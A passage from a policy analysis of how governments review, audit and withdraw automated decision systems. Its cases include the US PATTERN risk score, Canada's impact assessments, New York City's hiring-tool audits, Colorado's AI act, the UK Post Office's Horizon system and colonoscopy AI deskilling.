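The system also has a second part, a tool for identifying prisoners' needs, such as education or drug treatment. The bureau introduced it in January 2020, but the department did not publish a validation of it until September 2024. According to GAO, that review found that some of the assessments did not measure the needs they were supposed to.

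### Why a bad result changes so little

The reviews found errors, led to new weights and gave outsiders detailed figures by race and risk level. They may also have contributed to the new cutpoints. These are substantial benefits, and the department might have disclosed much less without a legal duty to publish.

But the act sets no level of inaccuracy or bias at which the bureau must stop using the score, and no penalty for a late report. It directs the Attorney General to reduce disparities "to the greatest extent possible", without a target or a deadline. The department can comply by continuing to look for a solution, as it has since 2021. Some governments have gone further, with reviews that can require an agency to stop using a system.

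The duty to report to Congress on the act as a whole lasted five years and expired in 2025. GAO has recommended that Congress consider extending it. As with the FBI audits under Section 702, lawmakers let a safeguard expire while the activity it covered could continue.

If PATTERN expired with nothing to replace it, some prisoners could stay in prison longer because the department had missed a deadline. The act requires a risk level for every prisoner, and those at minimum or low risk need that level to use their credits. It also lets the Attorney General use existing risk tools, but the obvious fallback, the bureau's older security classification, supplies many of PATTERN's items and might reproduce its bias.

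Congress could instead set a default that favors prisoners. For example, if the department failed to publish a satisfactory revalidation on time, medium-risk prisoners could use their credits without asking the warden until it did. Low-risk prisoners would lose nothing, and the department would have a strong reason to finish the report. But 58.9 percent of medium-risk men reoffended within three years, so Congress would have to accept some risk to the public to enforce the deadline this way.

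## Repeated impact assessments and audits: Canada, US agencies, New York City and Colorado

The yearly revalidation of PATTERN covers one score used by one agency. Canada, the US government, New York City and Colorado have written broader rules that require repeated assessments or audits for classes of automated systems. The rules differ most in what happens when a repeat assessment is bad, late or missing.

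| Rule | When the repeat is due | If the result is bad | If it is late or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | On a schedule the department chooses | Use continues, sometimes with added safeguards | Use continues, though the government can penalize the department |
| US federal memorandum | On a schedule the agency chooses | The agency must fix the problem, waive the requirement or stop | The same |
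| New York City's hiring law | Every year | Use continues | Use becomes unlawful |
| Colorado's 2024 act (never in force) | Every year and after major changes | The company must report any discrimination it finds | The state can sue, but use continues |

### How Canada scores a system

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making dates from 2019 and applies to about 97 federal institutions. It covers software that makes or supports a decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The software doesn't have to use AI, so a department could not avoid the directive by calling its algorithm rule-based, which is how Australia's aged-care department describes its own. The directive leaves out the tax agency, the armed forces and national security systems, and it exempts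 systems from before April 2020 until a department significantly modifies them.

Before using a system, a department must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about the steps the department has taken to reduce it. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the risk answers add up to at most 169 points, and the department's percentage of that maximum sets the impact level. The safeguards below come from the 2023 text of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

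| Level | Share of risk points | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little impact | Up to 25% | Software | Nobody |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | Software | Nobody |
| III, high | 51–75% | A person | The department's top official |
| IV, very high | 76% or more | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

From Level II, the department must also publish an outside expert's review and tell people that software is involved in the decision.

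A department can lower a system's level by earning at least 80 percent of the 77 mitigation points, which deducts 15 percent from its risk score. For example, a system with 98 risk points, or 58 percent, is at Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but with 62 its risk score falls to 83.3, or 49 percent, and it drops to Level II. That one extra point, perhaps for documenting a process, would remove the requirement for a person to make the final decision.

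The guidance also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This loses them points on mitigation questions, but makes the system look safer on risk questions. For example, a department that doesn't know how long the effects of its decisions last would record the shortest period. A renewal rule that counts missing evidence against the operator would do the opposite.

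### An example from employment insurance

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a machine-learning model that sorts old employment insurance claims awaiting recalculation. About 300,000 recalculations arrive each year, and more than 1.7 million arrived during the pandemic. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the person's benefit. The department can then close the files where the model predicts no change, which gives staff more time for the rest.

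| Answers | Risk points |
|---|---|
| Without the system, service would be late or inefficient | 2 |
| The decision concerns social assistance | 1 |
| The system supports an officer instead of replacing one | 2 |
| Little or no effect on rights, dignity, health, income or the environment | 5 |
| Effects are reversible and brief | 2 |
| The system uses protected personal information to make decisions about people | 7 |
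| It combines several data sources and connects to other systems | 8 |
| Government bodies control and collect the data | 3 |
| Total | 30 |

The scale used here appears to come from an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had a maximum of 126 risk points. On that scale the system scores 24 percent, which puts it at Level I. The department therefore did not need an outside review, a notice to claimants or anyone's approval. It earned 29 mitigation points, too few for the deduction.

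Most of the insurance model's risk points come from questions about data, and only five come from its effects on people. The department answered "no" when asked whether the stakes were very high. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) answered "yes" to that question for software that sorts work permit applications, which added four points (*Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, 2023). Four more points would have raised the insurance model's score to 27 percent and put it in Level II.

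That answer was debatable. The department reported that the model is 90 percent accurate at identifying claims with no change. It said the worst case would be the model classing a claim as unchanged when the claimant is owed more money. Staff check a random sample of the claims classed as unchanged and recalculate a benefit if the claimant asks about it, but a claimant who receives no notice has little reason to ask.

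### Canada's duty to review

The duty to repeat the assessment has grown. The 2021 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required an update only when a system's functionality or scope changed. By 2023, departments also had to review assessments on a schedule. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation document, proposed that a senior official approve each review, and the current guidance requires this approval. *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for managing AI risk in Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the compliance deadline for existing systems.

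The department still chooses how often to review. The guidance suggests more frequent reviews for Level III and IV systems and for those that affect many people, but it sets no maximum interval. A department can therefore schedule reviews far apart for a system it would rather not re-examine.

If a department starts using a Level II system for more serious decisions, a new assessment may move the system to Level III, where a person must make the final decision. This resembles conditional renewal. But the assessment score mainly reflects what a system does and what data it uses, so a system can become much less accurate and stay at the same level.

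Missing a review does not end permission to use the system. Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board could impose any measure allowed by the Financial Administration Act. The 2024 proposals would have deleted that clause because a broader policy already covered it. Departments can ask a government review board for an exception to a requirement, and the scope guide mentions no end date for exceptions.

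In Canada, a department needs the Treasury Board's approval before it launches a Level IV system, so the Board's ministers can refuse at the point when refusing is easiest. They don't have to approve the system again once the department has come to depend on it.

### How many assessments Canada has published

Five years after the directive began, departments had published few assessments. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted 18. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* counted 22 as of 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department.

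In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of federal AI, with 409 systems in 42 institutions. The register doesn't show how many assessments departments skipped, because not every system on it needs one. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found in *Bureaucratic Silences* that 86 percent of the systems were for internal use. The directive doesn't cover some internal tools, such as one that only summarizes news, but it may cover others, such as software that sorts visa files for officers. Finding the compliance rate would require checking which of the 409 systems support decisions about people, then adding the rule-based software that an AI register may leave out.

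Repeat assessments are even harder to count. The Open Government Portal shows that the immigration department released its assessment of visitor visa software in January 2022 and modified the record in January 2025. The portal also shows that the border agency released an assessment of a smartphone application in November 2024 and modified that record in February 2026. A modified record may contain a full reassessment or just a corrected translation. A department could make the difference clear by publishing each version with its date and score.

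The visa software also shows how much can change between assessments. It sorts applications by complexity and can approve an applicant's eligibility, but only officers can refuse an application. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that an outside review endorsed retraining the models every three months. On that schedule, the department would have retrained them about 12 times between the two dates on the portal. Retraining doesn't require a new assessment unless it significantly affects how the system works.

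The same study compared the assessment with applicants' posts on Reddit. The department had rated the software's effect on people's rights as "little to no impact", partly because the software cannot refuse anyone. Applicants wrote about waiting. One hoped her parents would get visas before her baby was born, and others tried to predict their waits from the official processing times. These posts are not a representative sample, and the software may have shortened waits by approving simple cases. But only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer, so a department could repeat the assessment every year and still record little about the harm that matters most to applicants.

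### The US rule that can require an agency to stop

US federal agencies have a much stricter rule on paper. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires agencies to stop using high-impact AI that does not meet minimum safeguards. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. The memo replaced a Biden administration memo that had a similar stop rule.

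Under the memo, an agency must test the AI before using it and complete an impact assessment. It must then monitor the results, train staff, provide human oversight, seek feedback from users and the public, and give affected people a way to appeal. The impact assessment must include a plan for reassessment, and someone who did not help develop the system must review it. If monitoring reveals a problem the agency cannot adequately reduce, it must stop using that function.

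The agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system, but must explain in writing why meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report waivers to OMB and review them every year. The annual review serves partly the same purpose as an expiry date, but the office that granted the waiver also decides whether it is still justified.

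The second ground for a waiver can favor agencies that depend on their software, and Europe's test of alternatives for hazardous chemicals can reward dependence in a similar way. For example, a benefits agency that has laid off the investigators who used to choose fraud cases by hand can more easily argue that stopping its software would be an unacceptable impediment.

Another weakness is that two agencies in the same department can use the same app on the public while at different stages of monitoring and assessing it. Officers from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection use a face recognition app called Mobile Fortify to identify people. Both agencies listed the app as high-impact and already in use in an inventory published in January 2026, about two months before the deadline. WIRED reported that Customs and Border Protection said it had sufficient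 monitoring, while ICE was still developing its monitoring and had not completed an impact assessment.

Agencies can also exempt limited pilots or decide that a system does not meet the definition of high-impact. There are good reasons for both options. For example, an agency cannot learn how a tool performs without trying it. But both are more ways for an agency to avoid the stop rule by its own decision. The number of systems that agencies switched off, and whether anyone depended on them, would therefore be a better test of the rule than the number they report as compliant.

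### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's Local Law 144 bars private employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using a tool.

This is close to periodic reauthorization. An employer whose audit is more than a year old can't lawfully use the tool again until it gets a new audit. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. However, no official reviews the new audit before the employer resumes using the tool, and the tool doesn't have to pass it.

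The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and combinations of these. Suppose a tool advances 100 of 200 men and 76 of 200 women. The selection rates are 50 percent and 38 percent, so women have an impact ratio of 38/50, or 0.76. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Under Local Law 144, the employer can publish the 0.76 and keep using the tool for another year. Similarly, a poor revalidation result does not require anyone to stop using PATTERN.

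An unfavorable audit could still have consequences under other laws, because a rejected woman could use the published figure in a discrimination claim. This risk gives employers a reason to improve their tools, but also to conclude that the audit law does not apply to them.

The definition makes that fairly easy. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. The city's rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If a recruiter tells the city that the score was one of several equal factors, an outsider would find that very hard to disprove.

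*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined how the law worked from a job seeker's perspective. 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3 percent). Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8.

Some of the 95 percent of employers for which the students found no audit may not have broken the law. They may not have used a covered tool, or they may have posted an audit where the students could not find it. The researchers call this "null compliance", since an absent audit could mean either that an employer broke the law or that the law didn't apply. The good ratios are equally hard to interpret, because employers with poor results may have dropped the tool, decided that it fell outside the law or chosen not to publish.

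In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about automated hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. Auditors made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75 percent of the calls about automated hiring never reached the right department.

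The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These are only potential cases because auditors, too, cannot always tell from a website whether a tool is covered, but a few borderline cases would not explain the difference between one and 17.

This law is poorly suited to enforcement through complaints. Candidates who receive no notice don't know that software scored their applications, and even those who do know can't see how it scored everyone else. The law's yearly deadline is stricter than anything in Canada's directive, but it has little force if the city doesn't know which employers must meet it.

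### What Colorado enacted and then replaced

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required organizations to complete an impact assessment for AI systems they used that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, housing, education, lending, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. They would have had to repeat the assessment at least once a year and do another within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification.

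Each assessment would have described the system's purpose, data, known limits and performance metrics. It would also have analyzed the risk of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce it. The organization would have checked every year that the system was not discriminating. If it found discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general, who could also have demanded to see the assessments.

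The act did not make permission to use a system depend on these requirements. A company that missed its yearly assessment would have broken the law, and the attorney general could have sued it, but it could have kept using the software in the meantime. If a company followed the rules, a court would have presumed that it had used reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The attorney general could have tried to rebut that presumption, so an assessment that recorded serious bias would have given the company little protection.

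None of these duties took effect. Governor Jared Polis warned about the burden on companies when he signed the act, and lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with SB 26-189, which is due to take effect in January 2027.

The new law still requires companies to tell people when they use covered technology in important decisions and to explain decisions that go against them. People can correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. Developers must still tell their customers how a system works and what its limits are. But lawmakers dropped the impact assessments, the yearly check for discrimination, the requirement for a risk management program and the general duty of reasonable care.

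The human review could help someone whose file contains an error, but it is much less useful against a pattern of unequal treatment. Suppose a landlord's screening software accepts 60 percent of applicants from one group and 45 percent of equally reliable applicants from another. A rejected applicant and the person reviewing the decision see only that one case. Someone would have to compare the groups to find the difference, and the new law no longer requires the landlord to do so on a schedule.

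### Slower cycles in California and New York State

California set a longer interval between reviews. Mondaq's *Automated decision making under the microscope* reports that the board of the state's privacy agency unanimously approved rules on automated decisions in July 2025. A business that uses automated decision technology to make a significant decision about a consumer must assess the privacy risks, review that assessment at least once every three years, and update it within 45 days of a material change.

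Under the rules, the assessment's goal is to restrict or prohibit the use of personal information when the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits, but the business itself weighs them. The three-year cycle is easier to meet than Colorado's yearly one would have been, but a hiring tool could go through many versions in that time. Whether those versions are reassessed sooner depends largely on what the business treats as a material change.

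New York State's LOADinG Act, as the governor signed it in December 2024, would have required state agencies to assess automated decision systems at least every two years and to stop using any system that an assessment found to produce discriminatory or biased outcomes. The original text allowed no partial remedy, such as turning off one feature. It also gave an agency that depended on its software a strong reason to commission an assessment that would not find bias. Amendments in 2025 put more emphasis on public disclosure and an inventory of systems.

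### The business case against repeating assessments

Companies object to these duties mainly because of their cost. An assessment takes time from lawyers, engineers and managers, and a small company may have to hire an outside firm. California's regulators responded by narrowing their rules on automated decisions before adopting them. CalMatters reported that, by the agency's estimate, the changes would cut businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million, and that about 90 percent of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. The savings came largely from covering fewer businesses, so the estimate is of little use in judging whether each assessment was worth its cost.

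Supporters reply that a second assessment should cost less than the first, because the company already has the description of the system and its data. They add that a company that uses software to reject people should already be measuring the results. That is more reasonable to expect of a large bank than of a small landlord who buys screening software and never sees the data behind it. Colorado's 2024 act partly addressed this by exempting some organizations with fewer than 50 employees, provided they did not train the system on their own data.

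The evidence better supports the complaint about vagueness. Under Colorado's act, a company would have had to judge whether software was a "substantial factor" in a decision and what "reasonable care" required. Supporters could answer that the attorney general had the power to write detailed rules, and that negligence law has long used similarly broad terms. But courts usually apply those terms after someone has been harmed, whereas a company has to decide in advance whether to pay for an assessment. New York City's experience suggests that companies in doubt will often decide they don't need one.

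New York City's definition is quite precise, but it depends on how much weight a recruiter gave the score, which only the employer knows. Narrowing the definition doesn't solve this problem. A definition based on facts that outsiders can check, such as whether software ranks applicants before a person reads their files, would give companies more certainty and less room to exempt themselves.

Critics also argue that repeated assessments become paperwork. Canada's questionnaire partly supports this, since a department can earn mitigation points for having a documented process without showing that the process works. Under Colorado's act, companies would have kept their assessments in their own files unless the attorney general asked for them, so officials might never have read most of them. Supporters can reply that when something goes wrong, an investigator can use these records to see what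 the company knew and when.

That reply justifies keeping records but not rewriting the same description every year. The results change, and an auditor can recalculate selection rates from new data fairly easily. Deciding what to do about a ratio of 0.76 is much harder, and both New York City and Colorado left that decision to the organization using the software.

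## What happens when an automated system people rely on is withdrawn

An organisation's decision to stop using software after a bad audit result depends partly on the consequences of stopping. The UK Post Office has wanted since 2012 to replace Fujitsu, the supplier of its branch accounting system, Horizon. As of December 2026, it still runs Horizon on a Fujitsu contract, although errors in the system contributed to one of the country's worst miscarriages of justice. Other public bodies have switched off automated systems within days.

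Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, records what each branch sells and pays out, and how much money it should hold. Between 1999 and 2015 the Post Office prosecuted about 700 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches, over shortfalls that Horizon reported, according to the BBC's *Post Office paid £600m to continue using Horizon*. The Post Office chose whom to prosecute, but Horizon's figures strongly shaped those decisions. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions on 23 April 2021, and a week later the Post Office agreed to extend Fujitsu's contract for Horizon. Parliament overturned hundreds more convictions in 2024.

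### Why the Post Office could not leave

The Post Office paid for Horizon, but the contract did not give it ownership of the core code. In May 1999, two months before the deal, the Treasury warned Prime Minister Tony Blair that whoever owned the code could "drive a costly settlement" if the Post Office wanted to change suppliers. The government went ahead after an independent panel judged the project viable. Without the code, the Post Office also could not inspect the part of the software that processed transactions, so it relied on Fujitsu's assurances that Horizon worked.

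The Post Office bought some rights to the software in 2023 for £10 million, though it is unclear whether they cover the core. IBM's attempt to replace the software had collapsed in 2016 at a cost of £40 million, and by 2023 a second attempt was failing. Ian Makgill, a procurement specialist, told the BBC that the lack of rights to the code probably contributed to IBM's failure, because IBM would have had to start from scratch.

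The second attempt to replace Horizon was an in-house system called New Branch IT. Its budget grew from £180 million to £1.1 billion, and government project reviewers rated it "currently unachievable", according to Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued?*. A consultancy, Public Digital, interviewed 47 people at the Post Office and found too few leaders with experience of a change on this scale. The team studying users' needs had shrunk from 20 people to four. Equipment bought for branches sat in a warehouse because the software was not ready. The Post Office abandoned the project in 2025 and sought outside suppliers under two contracts worth £492 million, as TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* reports.

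Branches cannot trade without Horizon in the meantime, because it handles banking, government services, mail, retail and other financial services. A minister, Baroness Jones, told the House of Lords in 2025 that removing Fujitsu immediately would mean closing every local post office. That is much more disruption than Parliament faced when France's camera trial lapsed, because operators there still had people watching the screens.

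### One more year, several times

| Extension agreed | Contract then ran until | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| After IBM's failure in 2016 | At least four more years | £107 million |
| April 2021 | March 2024, with an option for another year | £42.5 million |
| November 2024 | March 2026 | £63 million, including £21 million for upgrades |
| November 2025 | March 2027 | £41 million, including £3 million for upgrades |

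The 2021 figure proved too low, as the contract's total value rose by another £52.5 million before the next extension. This is consistent with the figure of more than £95 million for support until spring 2025 in Better Retailing's *Post Office IT chief quits amid delays to Horizon replacement*. The BBC's total of more than £600 million also includes other bridging contracts since 2012.

Each extension was easy to defend on its own. An extra year cost £41 million in 2025, compared with £1.1 billion for the in-house replacement. Post Office's *IT services* (2021), the official notice of that year's extension, argued that bringing in a temporary supplier would require two risky handovers within two or three years, while staying with Fujitsu would require only one. That was a good argument if a new system was about to arrive. Five years later, the Post Office is planning two handovers anyway,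 first to a new operator for Horizon and then to a new system.

Procurement law did little to stop the repeated extensions. British rules let a public body extend a contract without competition if changing supplier is impractical and would cause significant inconvenience or cost. Each extension can be worth up to half the original contract, regardless of earlier extensions. Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025) therefore compared £63 million with an original value of £846.7 million and reported an increase of 7.4 percent. The Post Office published a second notice under the same title that November, putting the next increase at 4.8 percent. By then the contract's total value had reached £2.479 billion, nearly three times the original. A renewal rule for software could fail in the same way if each reviewer considers only the cost of one more term.

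All three notices describe Horizon in almost the same words, as a complex system in outdated programming languages that no other supplier could simply take over. Yet in November 2025 the Post Office was already choosing a company to take it over. A handover was possible, but it would take longer than the few months left on the contract. Refusing to extend the contract was impossible at each deadline in large part because a handover took time to prepare, and the Post Office could have started preparing earlier.

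In July 2024, with nine months left on the contract, Fujitsu's manager for the Post Office account asked the Post Office to prepare for the end date (Walton, 2024, *Letter from Dan Walton to Simon Oldnall*). Walton complained that the Post Office was concentrating on an extension instead and still needed to appoint an exit manager. Fujitsu had reasons to blame others, but the Post Office was seeking an extension of up to five years.

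### The latest plan, and what could stop sooner

In mid-2026 the Post Office signed a contract for the consultancy Accenture to take over running Horizon. The contract for new branch software took longer, and Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* (2026) reported another postponement on 30 June. By August all the suppliers had signed. OneView Commerce will supply the software for branch counters, and Accenture will build the systems behind it. Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* gives no date for the switch, which will happen in phases.

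In late 2026 the Post Office announced that it had agreed dates with Fujitsu for a handover in summer 2027. The current extension ends on 31 March 2027, so the Post Office will apparently need another few months, as its November 2025 notice anticipated. The handover will change only who operates Horizon, and branches will keep using it until the new system is ready.

The replacement could create new dependence. According to the Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Services*, the Post Office has up to three years to start the branch software contract, which then runs for ten years. However, it has kept control over when it installs new versions. It separately awarded Accenture £45 million for back-office software without competition, because Accenture's tools were already embedded in the Post Office's systems and poorly documented.

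The Post Office could not stop using Horizon to process transactions, but it has brought no prosecutions based on Horizon's figures since 2015. The extension to March 2026 also removed Fujitsu's duty to support prosecutions and other litigation. A reviewer who cannot remove a system may still be able to forbid its most harmful use, as with the FBI's searches under Section 702.

The Post Office no longer prosecutes sub-postmasters over unexplained discrepancies in their Horizon accounts, but ending those prosecutions did not repair the system. In a 2024 survey of 1,015 sub-postmasters for the public inquiry into the Horizon scandal, seven in ten reported an unexplained discrepancy since January 2020. They still have to work with accounts they have reason to distrust.

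### What usually ends a system

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues identified 61 automated government systems that agencies had paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe, according to an announcement by the study's co-publisher, Carnegie UK (*New government technologies need more scrutiny*, 2022). They then examined some cases from fraud detection, policing and child welfare in detail.

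Agencies usually had more than one reason to stop using a system. Common reasons were lawsuits, press investigations, protests, critical official reviews and an agency's own doubts about whether the software worked. *Governments' use of automated decision-making systems reflects systemic issues of injustice*, a University of Southampton article on the project, cites facial recognition in Canada and the United States as an example of technology that agencies dropped after controversies became public.

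*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 cases, including systems that private companies abandoned because of actual or possible harm. It describes a process that begins when someone discovers a problem. People then work out its cause, publicise the problem and argue with the organisation, which eventually decides whether to stop and then has to carry out that decision. The process can return to an earlier stage, for example when an organisation makes a small change and critics find that the harm continues.

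Neither study gives the expiry of a fixed-term permission as a usual reason for withdrawing a system. Hardly any of these systems can have had an expiry date, so this is not evidence that such dates do not work. The finding shows that, without them, public bodies rely mostly on outsiders who notice a problem and have the means to pursue it.

The 61 and 40 cases cannot show how often organisations withdraw bad systems. Researchers could count only endings that left a public trace, so they would tend to miss tools that agencies quietly let lapse. Nobody knows how many comparable systems stayed in use, so researchers cannot calculate a rate. The samples also probably overstate the influence of lawsuits and journalists, because systems that end up in court or in a newspaper are much easier to find.

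Past withdrawals are a weak guide to how much harm it would do to withdraw a system people rely on, since many of the systems ended as pilots or soon after launch. In August 2020, for example, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to set school-leaving grades after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. About 39 percent of the grades were lower than teachers had recommended. Four days after publishing the results, the government replaced them with the teachers' grades, which schools had already submitted. Universities had to find extra places, but no one had to produce new grades.

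When Illinois's child welfare agency stopped using software that scored reports of abuse in 2017, it did not have to replace the service, because caseworkers had continued to investigate reports themselves. According to the *Chicago Tribune*, the software had given more than 4,000 children at least a 90 percent chance of death or serious injury within two years, yet it had missed some children who died. Its warnings were so common that caseworkers could not treat them all as emergencies.

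Withdrawal was harder in Michigan, where the unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in 2013 and cut roughly a third of its staff. The system could accuse people of fraud without any human involvement. The state later reviewed more than 22,000 of these findings and found that 93 percent were wrong. In 2015 the agency ended the worst use of MiDAS, fully automatic fraud findings. Like the Post Office, it still needed its system long afterward, and it kept MiDAS for its other work.

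### Towns that switched off licence-plate readers

Licence-plate readers photograph passing vehicles and check their plates against a list of wanted ones. Police can also search the stored records to see where a car has been. In 2025 and early 2026, dozens of American cities and towns ended contracts with the largest supplier, Flock Safety, or switched off its cameras. Many acted after learning that federal immigration officers or distant police forces had been able to search their data.

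| City | What happened | Was renewal the occasion? |
|---|---|---|
| Austin, Texas | The city let its trial end in June 2025 | Yes |
| Denver, Colorado | The council rejected an extension in May 2025, but the cameras stayed | Yes |
| Evanston, Illinois | The city switched off its cameras in August 2025 | No |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts | The city ended its contract in December 2025 | No |
| Santa Cruz, California | The council ended its contract in January 2026 | No |
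| Mountain View, California | The police chief switched off the cameras in February 2026 | No |

In Austin, the program's approaching end date gave opponents an obvious time to act. City auditors had found that some police searches lacked the required documentation, and residents had objected to possible immigration uses. When the city manager withdrew the renewal from the council's agenda, the program ended by default.

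The Denver vote was clearer but had less effect. The council unanimously rejected a $666,000 extension but, as with glyphosate, someone else could renew without its approval. The mayor's administration then kept the cameras under a deal worth slightly less than $500,000, the amount at which the council must approve a contract, and in October it accepted a free five-month extension.

In the other four cities, new information was enough to prompt action. Evanston acted after a state audit found that Flock had given US Customs and Border Protection access to Illinois data. Flock later put back some cameras it had removed, and the city covered them until they were removed again. Cambridge had already paused its cameras when it discovered that Flock had installed two more without the city's knowledge. These cities could end their contracts early, so they did not need to wait for a renewal date.

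Cities could also manage without Flock's cameras. Flock owns and maintains the equipment, so a city does not have to replace a large investment, and residents do not lose a service they use directly. Police lose a useful way to find stolen cars and trace suspects, and some crimes may go unsolved, but officers can still patrol, interview witnesses and ask for footage from private cameras.

These cancellations are a small share of the roughly 5,000 police customers Flock reports. Cities that quietly renewed attracted less attention than cities that refused, and some that left Flock may buy license plate readers from a competitor. The cases show that a city can refuse without losing much, but because these six were chosen for having acted, they don't show how many others considered the same evidence and kept their cameras.

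### How dependence builds up

Withdrawing an automated system can leave an agency short of staff if it cut jobs when it adopted the system. An agency that buys software to save money usually saves it by employing fewer people, as Michigan did. If it later stops using the software, it has to recruit and train replacements while work keeps arriving. Suppose 20 caseworkers each handled 500 claims a year before an agency automated the work and kept only five of them. Switching off the software would leave 7,500 claims a year with nobody to decide them.

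Contracts and data can also make a system hard to replace. A vendor may store records in a format that only its own software can read, or keep the rules that produced each decision secret. The agency then cannot give a new supplier a usable history, and may be unable to explain old decisions if people appeal. It can largely avoid these problems by demanding readable exports and rights to the code before signing. Once the service depends on the vendor, the agency has much less bargaining power, as the Treasury foresaw with Horizon.

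Links to other systems are harder to avoid, since they are often the reason for buying the software. A benefits score may feed payments, fraud checks and appointment scheduling. Replacing only the score then means finding every program that uses it and testing each one again. Horizon's designers combined so many services that a fault in one part could not easily justify removing the whole system. If the components had been separate, the Post Office could have replaced them one at a time, roughly as it now plans to do with its branch technology.

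Public expectations make a system harder to withdraw even when an older method still exists. The Post Office has more than 11,500 branches, and customers of over 30 banks and building societies use them for cash. Few of those customers would accept a return to paper accounts and longer queues because a reviewer had refused to reauthorize the software. Hospitals and patients put similar pressure on European lawmakers when medical device certificates were about to expire. People who are used to quick decisions may also defend a system that makes mistakes about others.

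### Whether people lose the skill to take over

A fallback that depends on human judgment works only if people can still exercise that judgment. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves.

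Four Polish centres introduced such software at the end of 2021. Afterwards, doctors did some examinations with it and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared only unaided examinations, those from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | At least one adenoma found |
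|---|---|---|
| Before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with its help | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. If the patients were comparable, then in about one patient in 17 the doctors missed adenomas they would previously have found. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other factors. They suggest that doctors who get used to the software's prompts become less attentive when working without it.

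That explanation is plausible, but the study cannot establish it, because the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use or avoid AI for three months and had no comparison group of centres that never introduced it. Venet Osmani, a clinical AI specialist at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the workload had also changed. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if their skills had not declined.

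The third row of the table is another reason for caution, because doctors using AI after its introduction found adenomas less often than unaided doctors had before. In trials, this kind of software generally raises detection, so either the doctors had lost so much skill that AI only partly made up for it, or something else about the patients or the work had lowered detection both with and without AI. Three months is also too short to tell whether the effect lasts, and nobody took the software away to see how quickly the doctors recovered.

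Evidence from aviation suggests that some skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' hand flying was somewhat rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Similarly, a caseworker in a benefits office might still be able to fill in the form but struggle to notice that an unusual case needed a different approach.

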